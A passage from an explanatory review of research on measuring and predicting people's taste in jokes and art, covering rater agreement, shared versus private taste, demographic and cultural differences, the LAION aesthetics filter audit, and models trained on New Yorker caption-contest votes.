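In the first row, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/4 = 0.83. In the second row, both raters put the jokes in the same order, but the second rater gives every joke two points more, and alpha falls to 0. Scores can therefore have a low alpha even when raters share the same taste, because some are stricter than others. Comparisons avoid this problem, because both raters would prefer C to B and B to A.

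*SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes HaHackathon, a contest for programs that recognize and rate humor. Twenty Americans, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70, judged each of its 10,000 short texts, most of which were tweets. They first said whether the text was meant to be funny and, if so, rated how funny it was from 1 to 5. Alpha, which measures agreement, was 0.736 for whether a text was meant to be funny, 0.518 for how offensive it was, and 0.124 for how funny it was.

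Part of the gap comes from the questions and the scoring. The instructions told raters to identify a joke by its setup and punchline, even if they didn't enjoy it. The scoring also counted "I don't get it" as a 0, so two raters could end up five points apart because one of them missed a reference. Still, agreement of 0.124 is close to chance.

### Careless raters and different tastes

An alpha of 0.124 could mean that people have very different senses of humor, or that many raters were tired, confused or clicking at random. Xu and colleagues distinguish errors, which a developer can reduce with clearer instructions or a better interface, from real differences of opinion, which the developer should keep.

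Meaney and colleagues checked for carelessness by including conventional jokes in every batch. They discarded 301 of 2,364 sessions because the rater recognized fewer than 60 percent of these jokes. This check catches people who ignored the instructions, but not someone who recognizes every joke and then picks a rating at random.

Suppose Ana gives joke A a 5 and joke B a 1, while Ben gives A a 1 and B a 5. If both give the same scores a week later, they have opposite tastes. But if Ana's scores have swapped and Ben's have changed erratically, their first disagreement wasn't evidence of different tastes. The first week's data are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking the same people to rate the jokes again. Recruiting another thousand people to rate each joke once wouldn't help, because a single rating doesn't show whether the person would give the same score again.

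People who rate the same item twice may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, so a gap of several days is better than a gap of several minutes. If they really change their minds between ratings, the change looks like an error. Jokes are harder to retest than paintings because a remembered punchline is no longer a surprise. Enjoyment probably fades faster for jokes that depend on surprise than for others, which would distort comparisons between jokes.

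### Splitting ratings into shared and private taste

With repeated ratings, researchers can divide each score into parts:

rating = overall average + work + person + person-by-work + error

Suppose the average score for a set of paintings is 4 out of 7. One popular painting usually scores a point above that. A strict rater usually scores paintings half a point below average, but likes this one 1.5 points more than its popularity and the rater's strictness would predict. The rater's expected score for this painting is 4 + 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 6. If the rater gives it a 7 this week, the extra point is error.

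A statistical model estimates how much each part of a rating varies across the whole collection. Differences between works' average ratings reflect shared taste, because they appear only if people tend to like the same works. Stable differences in which works each person prefers reflect private taste. If shared taste accounts for 1 unit of variance and private taste for 3, private taste makes up 3/(1 + 3) = 75 percent of the total.

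That calculation leaves out error and differences in how generously people score. Some researchers count generosity as part of private taste, because a person who gives high scores may really enjoy art more. If generosity accounted for another unit, the private share would be (3 + 1)/(1 + 3 + 1) = 80 percent. Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, think the right figure probably lies between the results of the two methods.

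Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied this method in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, then return a week later and do it again. About half rated by their own taste, and the others estimated what people in general would like. These are the results for the women who rated by their own taste:

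| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between works or faces (shared taste) | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Stable person-by-work differences (private taste) | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Differences in generosity | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Error | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Private share, leaving out generosity | 74% | 36% |
| Private share, counting generosity | 79% | 44% |

Leder and colleagues round these to 75 percent private taste for abstract art and 40 percent for faces. Carelessness can't explain the difference, because the women were only slightly less consistent about art than about faces but agreed with each other much less. Across the study, each woman's ratings of the same artworks a week apart had an average correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.80 for faces. The correlation between two women's ratings was only about 0.2 for artworks and about 0.5 for faces.

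Leder and colleagues also warn against Cronbach's alpha, a statistic with a confusingly similar name. It measures how reliable the average of all the ratings is, and it rises with the number of raters. For the artworks it was 0.92, but 48 raters would produce that value even if their average correlation with each other were only 0.2, since 48 × 0.2/(1 + 47 × 0.2) is 0.92. For the same reason, *The New Yorker* can produce a dependable ranking from readers who often disagree. A developer who sees only a high Cronbach's alpha may mistake a stable average for shared taste.

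The women who estimated other people's taste were more accurate for faces than for artworks. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the averages from women rating for themselves when judging faces, but only 0.64 when judging artworks. People seem to know which faces their society considers handsome, even if they prefer another kind, but have much less idea which abstract paintings others like. Asking raters to guess the public's taste is therefore a poor substitute for a survey when the works are unfamiliar.

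### How far these percentages generalize

The 75 percent figure comes from about 48 heterosexual women aged 19 to 33, most of them psychology students at the University of Vienna. None knew much about art. People so similar in age and education probably share more of their taste than the general public does, so private taste could matter even more in a wider population. The study gives no confidence intervals for the shares, because the usual methods work badly for variance estimates.

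The shares also depend on which works the researchers choose. Leder and colleagues used earlier ratings to pick a mixture of liked and disliked images. If they had used only well-liked paintings, people would have had less to agree about, and the private share would have risen even if nobody's taste had changed. Alpha also depends on the selection, and may fall if a comedy website deletes its worst jokes. The contrast between art and faces is more reliable than either percentage because the same women rated both, but the study compared abstract paintings with male faces, so the contrast may not hold for landscapes or jokes.

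A much larger study supports the contrast. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) analyzed ratings by 1,547 Australian twins aged 21 to 68. Differences between individuals, including how generously they rated overall, accounted for 69 percent of the total variance (error included) for abstract images, 44 percent for faces and 35 percent for scenes. Calculated the same way, the Vienna figures are about 60 percent for abstract art and 36 percent for faces, so the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures. Bignardi and colleagues excluded people whose ratings of repeated images correlated below 0.5, which would have raised the stable share somewhat.

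The twins' ratings are separate evidence that private taste is more than noise. Identical twins' ratings correlated at 0.64 on average across the three kinds of image, compared with 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. The differences are small, but random clicking wouldn't make relatives agree more than strangers.

Expertise made no significant difference to agreement when Specker and colleagues had 50 art history students and 50 psychology students twice rate three abstract artworks and the lines and colors in them. Hume might have suspected that low agreement came mainly from untrained eyes, in which case the art history students should have agreed more. Both groups together agreed on whether the whole works looked warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad, but not on the 11 other scales, and agreement on liking was especially low.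 Three artworks are too few to settle whether expertise matters, but the MFA writers did agree about prose much more than general readers did. The results may differ because writing programs teach their students to judge unfinished work, while art historians mostly study works that others have already judged important.

*Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* (Rosenbusch and Visser, 2023) cites an earlier study in which ratings of jokes varied more with the rater than with the joke, and most with the particular pairing of the two. Ratings of abstract art show the same pattern, unlike ratings of faces. But if raters in such a study see each joke only once, the variation attributed to pairings includes their errors as well as their private taste, so it is an upper limit on the effect of private taste.

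Measuring private taste properly costs more. Specker and colleagues paid each participant €30 for two sessions of up to an hour, or about €3,000 for 100 people's ratings of 37 images. Repeating only some of the works is cheaper. Of the 65 abstract images the twins rated, 15 were repeats, which increased the number of ratings by 30 percent instead of doubling it. Developers also need to record who gave each rating. Xu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings of AI assistants' answers, originally included only the average of five people's scores, and that its creators later released the individual scores.

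### Predicting which jokes divide people

HaHackathon tested whether programs could recognize divisive jokes from their wording, which would let developers skip the extra ratings. It labeled a joke controversial if the variance of its ratings was above 1.79, the median for the training set, so about half the jokes qualified. The best program at identifying jokes was right 98 percent of the time, but the winner at predicting controversy was right 49 percent of the time.

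The contest ranked programs by F1, a score that combines the share of controversial jokes a program finds with the share of its "controversial" labels that are correct. The winner scored 0.630. Five other teams had identical results, with an F1 of 0.624 and 45.4 percent of answers correct. A program that called every joke controversial would get the same results if 45.4 percent of the jokes were controversial, because it would find all of them and its F1 would be 2 × 0.454/(1 + 0.454), or 0.624. A program that called no joke controversial would have been right 54.6 percent of the time, more often than the winner. Meaney and colleagues concluded that the programs were learning something, but judging by these scores, they learned very little. The third-placed team labeled a joke controversial if its predicted funniness was 3 or more.

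The programs were small by today's standards, and a current model would probably do better, but the labels limit what any model can achieve. Twenty ratings give only a rough estimate of variance. A joke that measured 1.79 with one group of raters could easily measure 1.4 or 2.2 with another, which would change its label. High variance also doesn't distinguish a joke that some people love and others hate from one that confused its raters. A better test would be to ask the same people again a few weeks later, and call a joke divisive only if most of those who loved it and most of those who didn't still felt the same way.

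## How humor and taste differ between groups and cultures

A developer could ask users their age and nationality to help predict which jokes they will like, but the answers would be of little use if people who share both traits disagree as much as people who don't. The Vienna study suggests that a lot of disagreement remains within groups, since even young women mostly from one university differed widely over abstract art. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports that individual differences commonly explain at least half the variance in aesthetic judgments. Groups can still differ on average when their members disagree with one another.

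### Countries

*Beyond Laughter* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese and American humor in five studies. Chinese participants were more likely to produce humor with a profound meaning, to appreciate it, and to associate humor with such meaning. A system trained on American ratings might therefore undervalue a joke that makes a serious point. But a difference that appears in all five studies can still be small compared with the differences among Americans, so the findings don't justify assuming that a particular Chinese user wants profound jokes.

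*The Impact of Culture and Social Distance on Humor Appreciation* (Cao, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese participants enjoyed a joke more, and were more willing to share it, when it involved people distant from them rather than close to them. American participants showed little of this effect. The Chinese result fits the benign-violation account, since a mishap may seem less harmless when it happens to a relative. The same joke could therefore be preferred to another in one country but not in the other, depending on who is in it.

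Other research on culture and humor is less useful for predicting ratings because it concerns attitudes toward humor or the ability to produce it. *To Be or Not To Be Humorous?* reports that Westerners see humor as a trait anyone can have, while Chinese participants associate it with professionals. *Cultural tightness reduces a person's ability to be funny* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people from cultures with strict social norms tend to be worse at coming up with funny material. People who associate humor with professionals, or who can't write jokes, may still have firm opinions about which comedians are funnier.

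Translation can also make groups look more different than they are. *Psychometric Analysis and Cross-Cultural Comparisons* compared Italian and English versions of a humor questionnaire and found that Italian and English speakers with a similar sense of humor answered four of the 29 items differently. Italian speakers, for example, were less likely to agree with "I often tell jokes." A gap between the national averages could therefore come from the wording.

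Visual taste is easier to compare across cultures because pictures need no translation. In *Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World*, Reinecke and Gajos collected 2.4 million ratings of websites' visual appeal from nearly 40,000 people of diverse backgrounds. The preferred levels of colorfulness and complexity varied strongly between groups. If one group likes pale pages and another likes bright ones, a design that aims for the average, such as a moderately colorful page, may suit neither.

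People in different countries may also respond to different features of the same painting. *Cross-cultural comparison of beauty judgments in visual art* trained separate models to predict Japanese and German speakers' ratings from 17 attributes. Eight attributes differed in importance between the two groups. Japanese speakers found paintings with finer brushstrokes more beautiful, while brushwork made no difference to German speakers' ratings. A taste predictor trained only on the German speakers' ratings would learn to ignore brushwork.

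These differences still leave most of an individual's taste unexplained. *Adolescents' cross-cultural aesthetic preferences are shaped by cultural background* reports that 400 teenagers tended to prefer art from their own tradition. Cultural background had a correlation of 0.25 in size with liking Chinese art and 0.27 with liking Western art. Squaring these correlations shows that background accounts for only 6 or 7 percent of the variance.

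### Age and gender

In *Keep joking*, a questionnaire study of six kinds of humor, younger adults reported enjoying humor more than older adults did, but both groups ranked the kinds in much the same order. An older panel might therefore give lower scores than a younger one and still choose most of the same winners. The sample was modest and unbalanced, so the study could have missed some differences in ranking. The questionnaire also covered kinds of humor rather than individual jokes, and two people who both enjoy dark humor may disagree about which dark jokes are funny.

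Gender differences in humor depend on the kind of joke. Earlier studies summarized in *Don't Take it Personally* (2022) repeatedly found that men tolerate aggressive humor more than women do, but found no difference for nonsense or neutral jokes. In another experiment, researchers made some participants feel powerful, and those participants found jokes about other people funnier and less offensive. Some of the gap between men and women may therefore come from social position, which can change.

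*Is an Ideal Sense of Humor Gendered?* compares how people's descriptions of an ideal sense of humor vary by gender and nationality. Americans, Iranians and Turks all mentioned creativity most often. Americans mentioned hostility or sarcasm next, while Iranians mentioned a connection with real life. Country predicted the answers much more strongly than gender, and men and women did not differ significantly on any single trait.

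### Grouping people by how they vote

Researchers can also ignore demographics and group people by the jokes they choose. Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Laughs with Whom?*. They recorded who cast each vote on Oogiri Sogo, the Japanese joke site they had used before. Users can cast up to three votes per prompt, including more than one for the same reply. The researchers kept the 276 users who had cast at least 100 votes, then dropped replies with fewer than three votes from those users. This left 57,751 votes on 14,389 replies.

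They listed how many votes each user gave to every reply. They gave popular replies less weight because two people who both chose an obscure reply probably have more in common than two who both chose the week's favorite. They then compressed each list to 100 numbers and used K-means, a standard algorithm, to sort users with similar numbers into seven groups.

To find out what each group liked, the researchers described every reply by 45 features of its wording, such as length, and 11 comic strategies, such as parody. GPT-5.1 assigned the strategies, and people who checked a sample judged 85.5 percent of its labels correct. Within each group, the researchers then compared replies to the same prompt. If the reply with more votes contained dialogue and the other contained slang, that counted as a win for dialogue over slang. The Bradley–Terry model turned these results into a score for each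 feature. In group C1, self-deprecation scored 0.61 and reusing a name from the prompt scored −0.27, so self-deprecation should win about 71 percent of comparisons between the two.

| Group | Highest-scoring features | Lowest-scoring features |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Parentheses, dialogue, several sentences | Self-deprecation, surreal nonsense, replies that are short for the prompt |
| C1 | Self-deprecation, ending on an adjective, personification | Names from the prompt, exaggeration, ending on an ellipsis |
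| C2 | Self-deprecation, miniature stories, ending on a question | Names from the prompt, ending on an ellipsis, exaggeration |
| C3 | Parentheses, ending on an ellipsis, many spaces | Miniature stories, exaggeration, verbs from the prompt |
| C4 | Ending on an ellipsis, self-deprecation, parentheses | Internet slang, exaggeration, meta humor |
| C5 | Internet slang, exaggeration, names from the prompt | Surreal nonsense, ending on an adjective, very long replies |
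| C6 | Surreal nonsense, names from the prompt, parody | Ending on an ellipsis, internet slang, parentheses |

Most groups also liked wordplay and replies of medium length. Some of the scores are hard to interpret, such as the one for parentheses, which aren't funny in themselves. They may be common in some kind of joke that the labels didn't capture.

The boundaries between the groups are weak. C1 and C2 share their favorite feature and all three of their least favorite. The silhouette score, a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.025, so users were hardly closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. K-means produces as many groups as researchers specify, even when people vary continuously. The groups may also partly reflect which prompts people voted on. Two users who were active in the same months would have more votes in common than two who never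 saw the same prompts, whatever their sense of humor. Murakami and colleagues acknowledge that missing votes could affect the grouping in this way.

They also had three language models pick the funniest reply to each of 897 prompts, from about 16 candidates, and calculated feature scores from the models' choices. These scores correlated positively with those of C0, the group that liked dialogue and replies of several sentences (0.57 for GPT-5.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.39 for Gemini 3 Pro). They correlated negatively with the scores for all users together (between −0.22 and −0.36), partly because the models favored very long replies, which most groups disliked. A developer who used these models to choose jokes for the whole site would mostly serve people with C0's taste.

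Persona prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a described kind of person, changed how closely the models matched each group. Gemini's correlation with group C0 rose from 0.39 to 0.63 when it answered as a 45-year-old woman, and its correlation with group C3 rose from 0.10 to 0.34 when it answered as a 20-year-old man. The effect was weaker for GPT-5.1 and Claude. Six personas and seven groups give 42 correlations, so a few should rise by chance.

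The site has no verified information about its voters, so the study can't show that C0 consists of middle-aged women, or whether the seven groups follow age and gender or cut across them. The persona may have worked because the model associates 45-year-old women with a liking for dialogue.

### How much demographics predict

HUMAINE, a project by Prolific, records who its raters are. Each participant chooses a topic, sends the same messages to two anonymous models, and says which was better. The project concerns chatbot answers rather than jokes or art. Prolific sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in how developers choose them.

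Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used this method with 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to rank 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5 percent compared with 9.7 percent for the youngest group.

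In *The State of HUMAINE*, a later report covering 51 models and data up to June 2026, Prolific concludes that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 percent of how people judge. This is consistent with the changes in rank, because a small difference between groups can reorder a leaderboard. Suppose 52 percent of Americans and 48 percent of Britons prefer model A to model B. Knowing someone's country would let us guess their choice correctly only 52 percent of the time, and country would explain less than 0.2 percent of the variance. But A would still rank above B in the US and below it in Britain. Many of the models are nearly tied, so shifts of this size can move one of them several places.

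One percent is also more than it sounds, because with two equally large groups it corresponds to 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other choosing A. A company with millions of users would want to know about that difference, even though it helps little in predicting any one user's choice.

The 1 percent figure is less clear than the headline suggests, because in the detailed results it refers to how much people write in their optional comments. To study the judging itself, Prolific sorted votes into three styles. In about 42 percent of votes, the winner was better or tied on nearly everything. In 41 percent, a few qualities decided the choice and the rest tied, and in 17 percent the rater preferred a model despite finding it worse in some respect. The association between these styles and demographics was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is strong evidence that people of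 different ages and countries weigh answers in similar ways. But two people can judge in the same style and still choose different answers. The 1 percent figure also doesn't cover politics, which Petrova and colleagues found shifted ranks slightly more than ethnicity did.

People tended to repeat their own style. Among 9,681 raters with at least two comparisons, a given style recurred 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. For some pairs of models, the winner's share of the vote differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles, much more than between demographic groups. However, Prolific worked out the styles from the same ratings that contained the votes, so a developer couldn't use them to predict a vote.

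Personal information of any kind hardly helped Prolific predict which answer a rater would prefer. Its programs picked the preferred answer about 66 percent of the time from the conversation alone. Adding a rater's past reasoning changed accuracy by about one percentage point, and sorting people into hidden preference groups did not improve it. On this evidence, grouping people by behavior was no better than grouping them by demographics.

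That result may not carry over to art. People asking for help with a tax form want roughly the same things from an answer, but two people looking at an abstract painting may want entirely different things from it. HUMAINE's design also makes private taste hard to detect. Each participant had a separate conversation, so no two people judged the same pair of answers. No participant has yet judged the same pair twice either, as participants in the Vienna study did with paintings.

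### One community's taste in a widely used filter

Average differences between groups matter most when a developer collects ratings from one community and uses them for everyone. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores images out of 10 for how much people would like them. LAION, a German nonprofit, used it to select pictures from a collection of 5.86 billion, and Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the selection. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines which images the predictor favors and where those preferences came from.

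About 60 percent of the images used to train LAION's aesthetic predictor came from an English-language photography contest site and had about 210 ratings each. Another 34 percent were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87 percent of the scores. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6 percent. Most images outside the photography collection had only one rating. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone. He chose its design by looking at the results, and gave the three collections equal weight because that suited his "subjective taste". He encouraged others to improve on it, but LAION had not released a replacement by January 2026.

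Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's Islamic or Egyptian departments or from its department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. In a separate collection of mostly Western art, 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted city streets, passed the threshold, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso.

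Taylor and colleagues see the museum results as a preference for Western and Japanese art, but the type of object explains at least part of them, as they partly acknowledge. The predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects wherever the objects come from. Only one of 37,709 items of European sculpture and decorative art passed, and none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works did. Museums hold many carvings, vessels and textiles from Africa and the Islamic world, so a fairer test of cultural bias would compare only paintings across cultures.

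The preference for recognizable scenes is clearer, since none of 4,968 abstract paintings passed the filter. Taylor and colleagues suggest calling the predictor a measure of photorealism, but Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median score than realist ones, so its scores seem to depend more on how pleasant the view is than on photographic accuracy. The filter also affects which people appear in training data. Images were more likely to pass if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

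The audit doesn't show how much of this came from the raters' backgrounds, because the choice of training images matters too. A predictor trained mostly on contest photographs might undervalue sculpture even if people from every country had rated the photographs. To separate the two causes, researchers could have people from other backgrounds rate the same images and then retrain the predictor on the new ratings.

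Training a model on different people's ratings might change some of its preferences but not others. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) scored AI-generated faces with three automated measures of attractiveness trained on ratings from different populations. One measure ranked faces generated from prompts for White people first and another ranked Korean faces first, but all three ranked Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three. The gaps between White and Black faces were much smaller when the same measures scored photographs of real people, so the raters weren't the only cause of the gaps among generated faces.

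### What a balanced panel secures

A demographically balanced panel keeps a developer from mistaking one group's average for everyone's. Suppose 80 percent of younger people and 30 percent of older people prefer a pun to a surreal joke, and the two groups are equally large. A panel of young volunteers would show 80 percent support for the pun, while a balanced panel would show 55 percent. A balanced panel would also have been better than the handful of AI enthusiasts who supplied most of the ratings for LAION's generated pictures.

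If the panel is large enough, the developer can also report each group's results separately. But a panel of 240 people balanced across three age groups, two genders and four ethnicities has only ten people in each combination, too few to conclude much about any of them. The balance also covers only the places and characteristics the developer chose. HUMAINE's panels, for example, provide no evidence about Chinese or Japanese users, and everyone in them had signed up for paid online tasks.

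Balancing a panel across groups doesn't address disagreement within them. If 60 percent of people of every age and country prefer a pun to a surreal joke, a panel with any mix of ages and countries will choose the pun, and the other 40 percent will always be outvoted. A fairer version of the LAION predictor would have the same problem because it would still give each picture a single score. Taylor and colleagues recommend measuring describable qualities such as photorealism instead, so that artists can choose a model that suits them.

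To serve the people who keep losing, a developer needs to identify them by having the same people judge many of the same works. The developer could group people by their choices on half the works, then check whether those groups predict choices on the other half better than age, gender and country do. This test would also show whether loosely separated groups, like the seven on Oogiri Sogo, reflect lasting differences in taste.

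## Training a model to predict what people will like

Most taste predictors give each work a single score, as the Bradley–Terry model does, so they can't distinguish raters who waver from two camps with fixed preferences. If joke A beats joke B in 60 percent of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by ln 1.5, about 0.41, whether every rater picks A 60 percent of the time or 60 percent of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B.

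A program that has no information about who is judging can predict at most 60 percent of the choices on this pair, which it does by answering A every time. More data and a larger network won't raise that limit. Identifying the judge could let the program predict every choice if some people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, but it wouldn't help if each person's choice varies from one time to the next.

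The limit applies only to tests of individual choices. Many tests instead score a program on whether it picks the joke most people preferred. On this pair, answering A would count as fully correct, so a program can get a perfect score on such a test and still be wrong about 40 of every 100 readers.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

When people give ratings, a developer can keep more of the information. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025) gives an example from PARA, a collection of rated photos, in which 24 people gave one photo an average score of 3.46 out of 5. Eight gave it 3.5, but two gave it 2 and two gave it 4.5. A program trained on the average gets no information about those four scores, while one trained on the whole distribution learns how many people gave each score, though not who they were.

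*NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) took networks that could already recognize objects in pictures and replaced the last layer with ten outputs, one for the probability of each score from 1 to 10. It trained them on about 255,000 photos from a contest site for amateur photographers, each rated by about 200 people.

The training penalty was a version of the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. For example, if half of a photo's raters give it 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, a prediction that everyone will give it 3 has a distance of 2, because all the probability has to move two points. A prediction that half will give it 2 and half will give it 4 has a distance of 1. Both predictions have the right average, so a program trained only on averages would treat them as equally good.

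The distance is found by measuring, for each score, the gap between the share of people who gave that score or lower and the share the model predicted, then adding up the gaps. Talebi and Milanfar squared the gaps during training because this makes the network easier to adjust.

On new photos, the best network's predicted average ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the real averages. For the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread, the correlation was only 0.23. Too few ratings are unlikely to explain this, because 200 ratings give a typical standard deviation of 1.43 to within about 0.07, and the photos that Talebi and Milanfar print as examples range from 1.04 to 2.15. The researchers suggest that unconventional photos divide people more. If so, a network has to learn what viewers consider unconventional, which may be harder than learning that they like sunsets.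 The programs in the HaHackathon contest had similar trouble with divisive jokes.

*XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) used a newer network of the same design to predict how 129 people in Japan would rate art, fashion and landscapes. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.42 with each person's ratings. GPT-5.4 scored 0.28, Claude Opus 4.6 0.25 and Gemini 3.0 Flash 0.24, even though the researchers gave these models each person's age, personality and other details. But the language models were given no example ratings, while the network seems to have trained on other people's ratings of the same pictures.

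The network was also close to the limit for a program that ignores who is judging. For art, the agreement between two people's ratings was 0.24. Its square root, 0.49, is roughly the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of a very large crowd. The true limit is a little higher, because differences in how generously people rate lower the 0.24 figure. The network reached 0.47 for art, so analyzing the pictures better could have added little. A model also trained on 100 of each person's own ratings reached 0.54.

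Language models that can read images also produce a kind of distribution, because they calculate a probability for each number before writing a score from 1 to 10. Normally the user sees only the most likely number. *Undertone* (2026) multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results to get an expected score, which separates pictures that would otherwise tie. For example, a model might give one picture a 40 percent chance of a 6, 35 percent of a 7 and 25 percent of an 8, and another a 45 percent chance of a 6, 35 percent of a 5 and 20 percent of a 4. Both pictures would normally get a 6, but their expected scores are 6.85 and 5.25.

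Those probabilities may only reflect the model's uncertainty about which number to write. A developer would have to check them against real distributions of ratings before using them to forecast how people will split.

### Learning the taste of caption-contest voters

Most work on predicting humor has aimed at the average preference. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) turned the *New Yorker* caption contest into a set of tests for language models and treated the magazine's editors and its voting readers as separate audiences.

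Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, tried to predict the readers' ranking. Their program had to choose between a caption from the top ten and one ranked around 1,000th, a task earlier models got right about 67 percent of the time. A harder version compared captions ranked in the 30s with captions ranked just after 300th. They used 279 cartoons for training and another 100 for testing.

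They first corrected the descriptions of the cartoons, because the program read these and not the drawings. GPT-4o had made mistakes in 89 of 379 descriptions. One described two tourists with a map at the foot of a pyramid, but the cartoon showed a clerk selling hot dogs to a woman. Correcting the mistakes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70 to 73 percent.

Next, they had OpenAI's o1-preview explain why each caption was funny, which raised accuracy to 76 percent. Explanations by GPT-4o itself lowered accuracy to 71 percent. A humor expert judged that more than 85 percent of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke. But they told o1-preview that every caption was a winner, including those ranked around 1,000th, so it argued for both captions in each comparison and could explain a joke well without predicting whether readers found it funny.

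Persona prompting added little. GPT-4o was right 73.5 percent of the time with no persona, and its accuracy with one ranged from 70.2 percent as a *New Yorker* editor to 76.5 percent as a female lawyer. Most of these figures come from 200 comparisons, where a difference of three points could easily be chance. The effects on other models were larger but inconsistent. Answering as a *New Yorker* reader raised Gemini's accuracy from 47 to 61.5 percent but lowered o3-mini's from 70 to 60 percent.

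Training on the readers' choices made the biggest difference. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 caption pairs and compared it with five experts, including well-known cartoonists and editors.

| Judge | Top 10 or about 1,000th | 30s or just after 300th |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompts only | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned, without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned, with explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |
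| Experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The fine-tuned model scored 82.4 percent on the easier pairs in the preprint by Zhou and colleagues, and 84.7 percent in the published version. Either figure puts it about level with the experts, but they judged only 50 pairs at each level, so their majority vote has a standard error of more than five points, which is too large to rank them against the model. The best of the experts was Bob Mankoff, who created the contest and co-wrote the paper.

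The 84.7 percent figure measures how often the model agrees with a ranking that combines many readers' ratings of each caption, not how often it would agree with any one reader. In the earlier experiment with paid crowd workers, people comparing captions from similar ranks chose the higher-ranked one only about 61 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model is much better than an ordinary person at predicting which captions the crowd preferred, which is useful for a magazine with 6,000 captions to sort.

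### Teaching a model how a caption works

In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to reason about captions as well as predict which ones people preferred. They call the method incongruity-resolution supervision, after the incongruity theory of humor. They applied it to Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model that can process the cartoon images directly.

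The model first trained on about 6.3 million tokens (words and pieces of words), about 70 percent from podcasts, commentaries and books on cartoon captions and the rest from general text. It then trained on 5,163 worked examples of choosing a caption. DeepSeek-R1 drafted these from descriptions of the cartoons, human annotators corrected the ones that failed automatic checks, and GPT-4o rewrote them in the style of a caption writer. One example uses a cartoon of a giant amoeba spilling out of its airplane seat. The reasoning identifies the amoeba as the oddity, rules out four captions that don't fit, and arrives at "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats."

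In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model earned 0.4 points for choosing the right caption and up to 0.2 for following the required format. If the choice was right, a small language model could add up to 0.2 for reasoning based on the picture and up to 0.2 for style. A wrong choice therefore earned at most 0.2, however well the model described the cartoon.

After training, the largest version was right 76.1 percent of the time on the ranking test from *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, up from 55.6 percent. OpenAI's o3 got 62.9 percent and a group of 21 graduate students got 65.6 percent. But on pairs like those in Zhou and colleagues' study, the trained model got 62.6 percent of the easier ones right and did no better than guessing on the harder ones, at 50.9 percent.

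The model may have learned experts' taste rather than voters'. It had trained on hours of talk by editors and caption writers, and on comparisons like those in the older test. Vural and colleagues say that test was built from captions that reached the contest's final. An expert on their team scored 100 percent on it but 60 and 40 percent on the pairs based on readers' rankings. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts care more about originality and craft, while the public prefers captions that are easy to get. One expert is weak evidence, especially since the five in Zhou and colleagues' study averaged 78 percent on similar pairs.

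It is also unclear how much the worked examples helped. In a smaller version of the model, training on them alone raised accuracy on the older ranking test from 55.1 to 56.9 percent, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 59.0 percent. With 385 test pairs, each figure could be off by about five points. All the stages together reached 64.4 percent. But Vural and colleagues compared five ways of weighting the rewards on the same test questions and kept the one with the best overall results, which somewhat inflates the 64.4 percent figure. A version that weighted accuracy, perception and style equally got 59.7 percent.

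### Writing preferences without obvious mistakes

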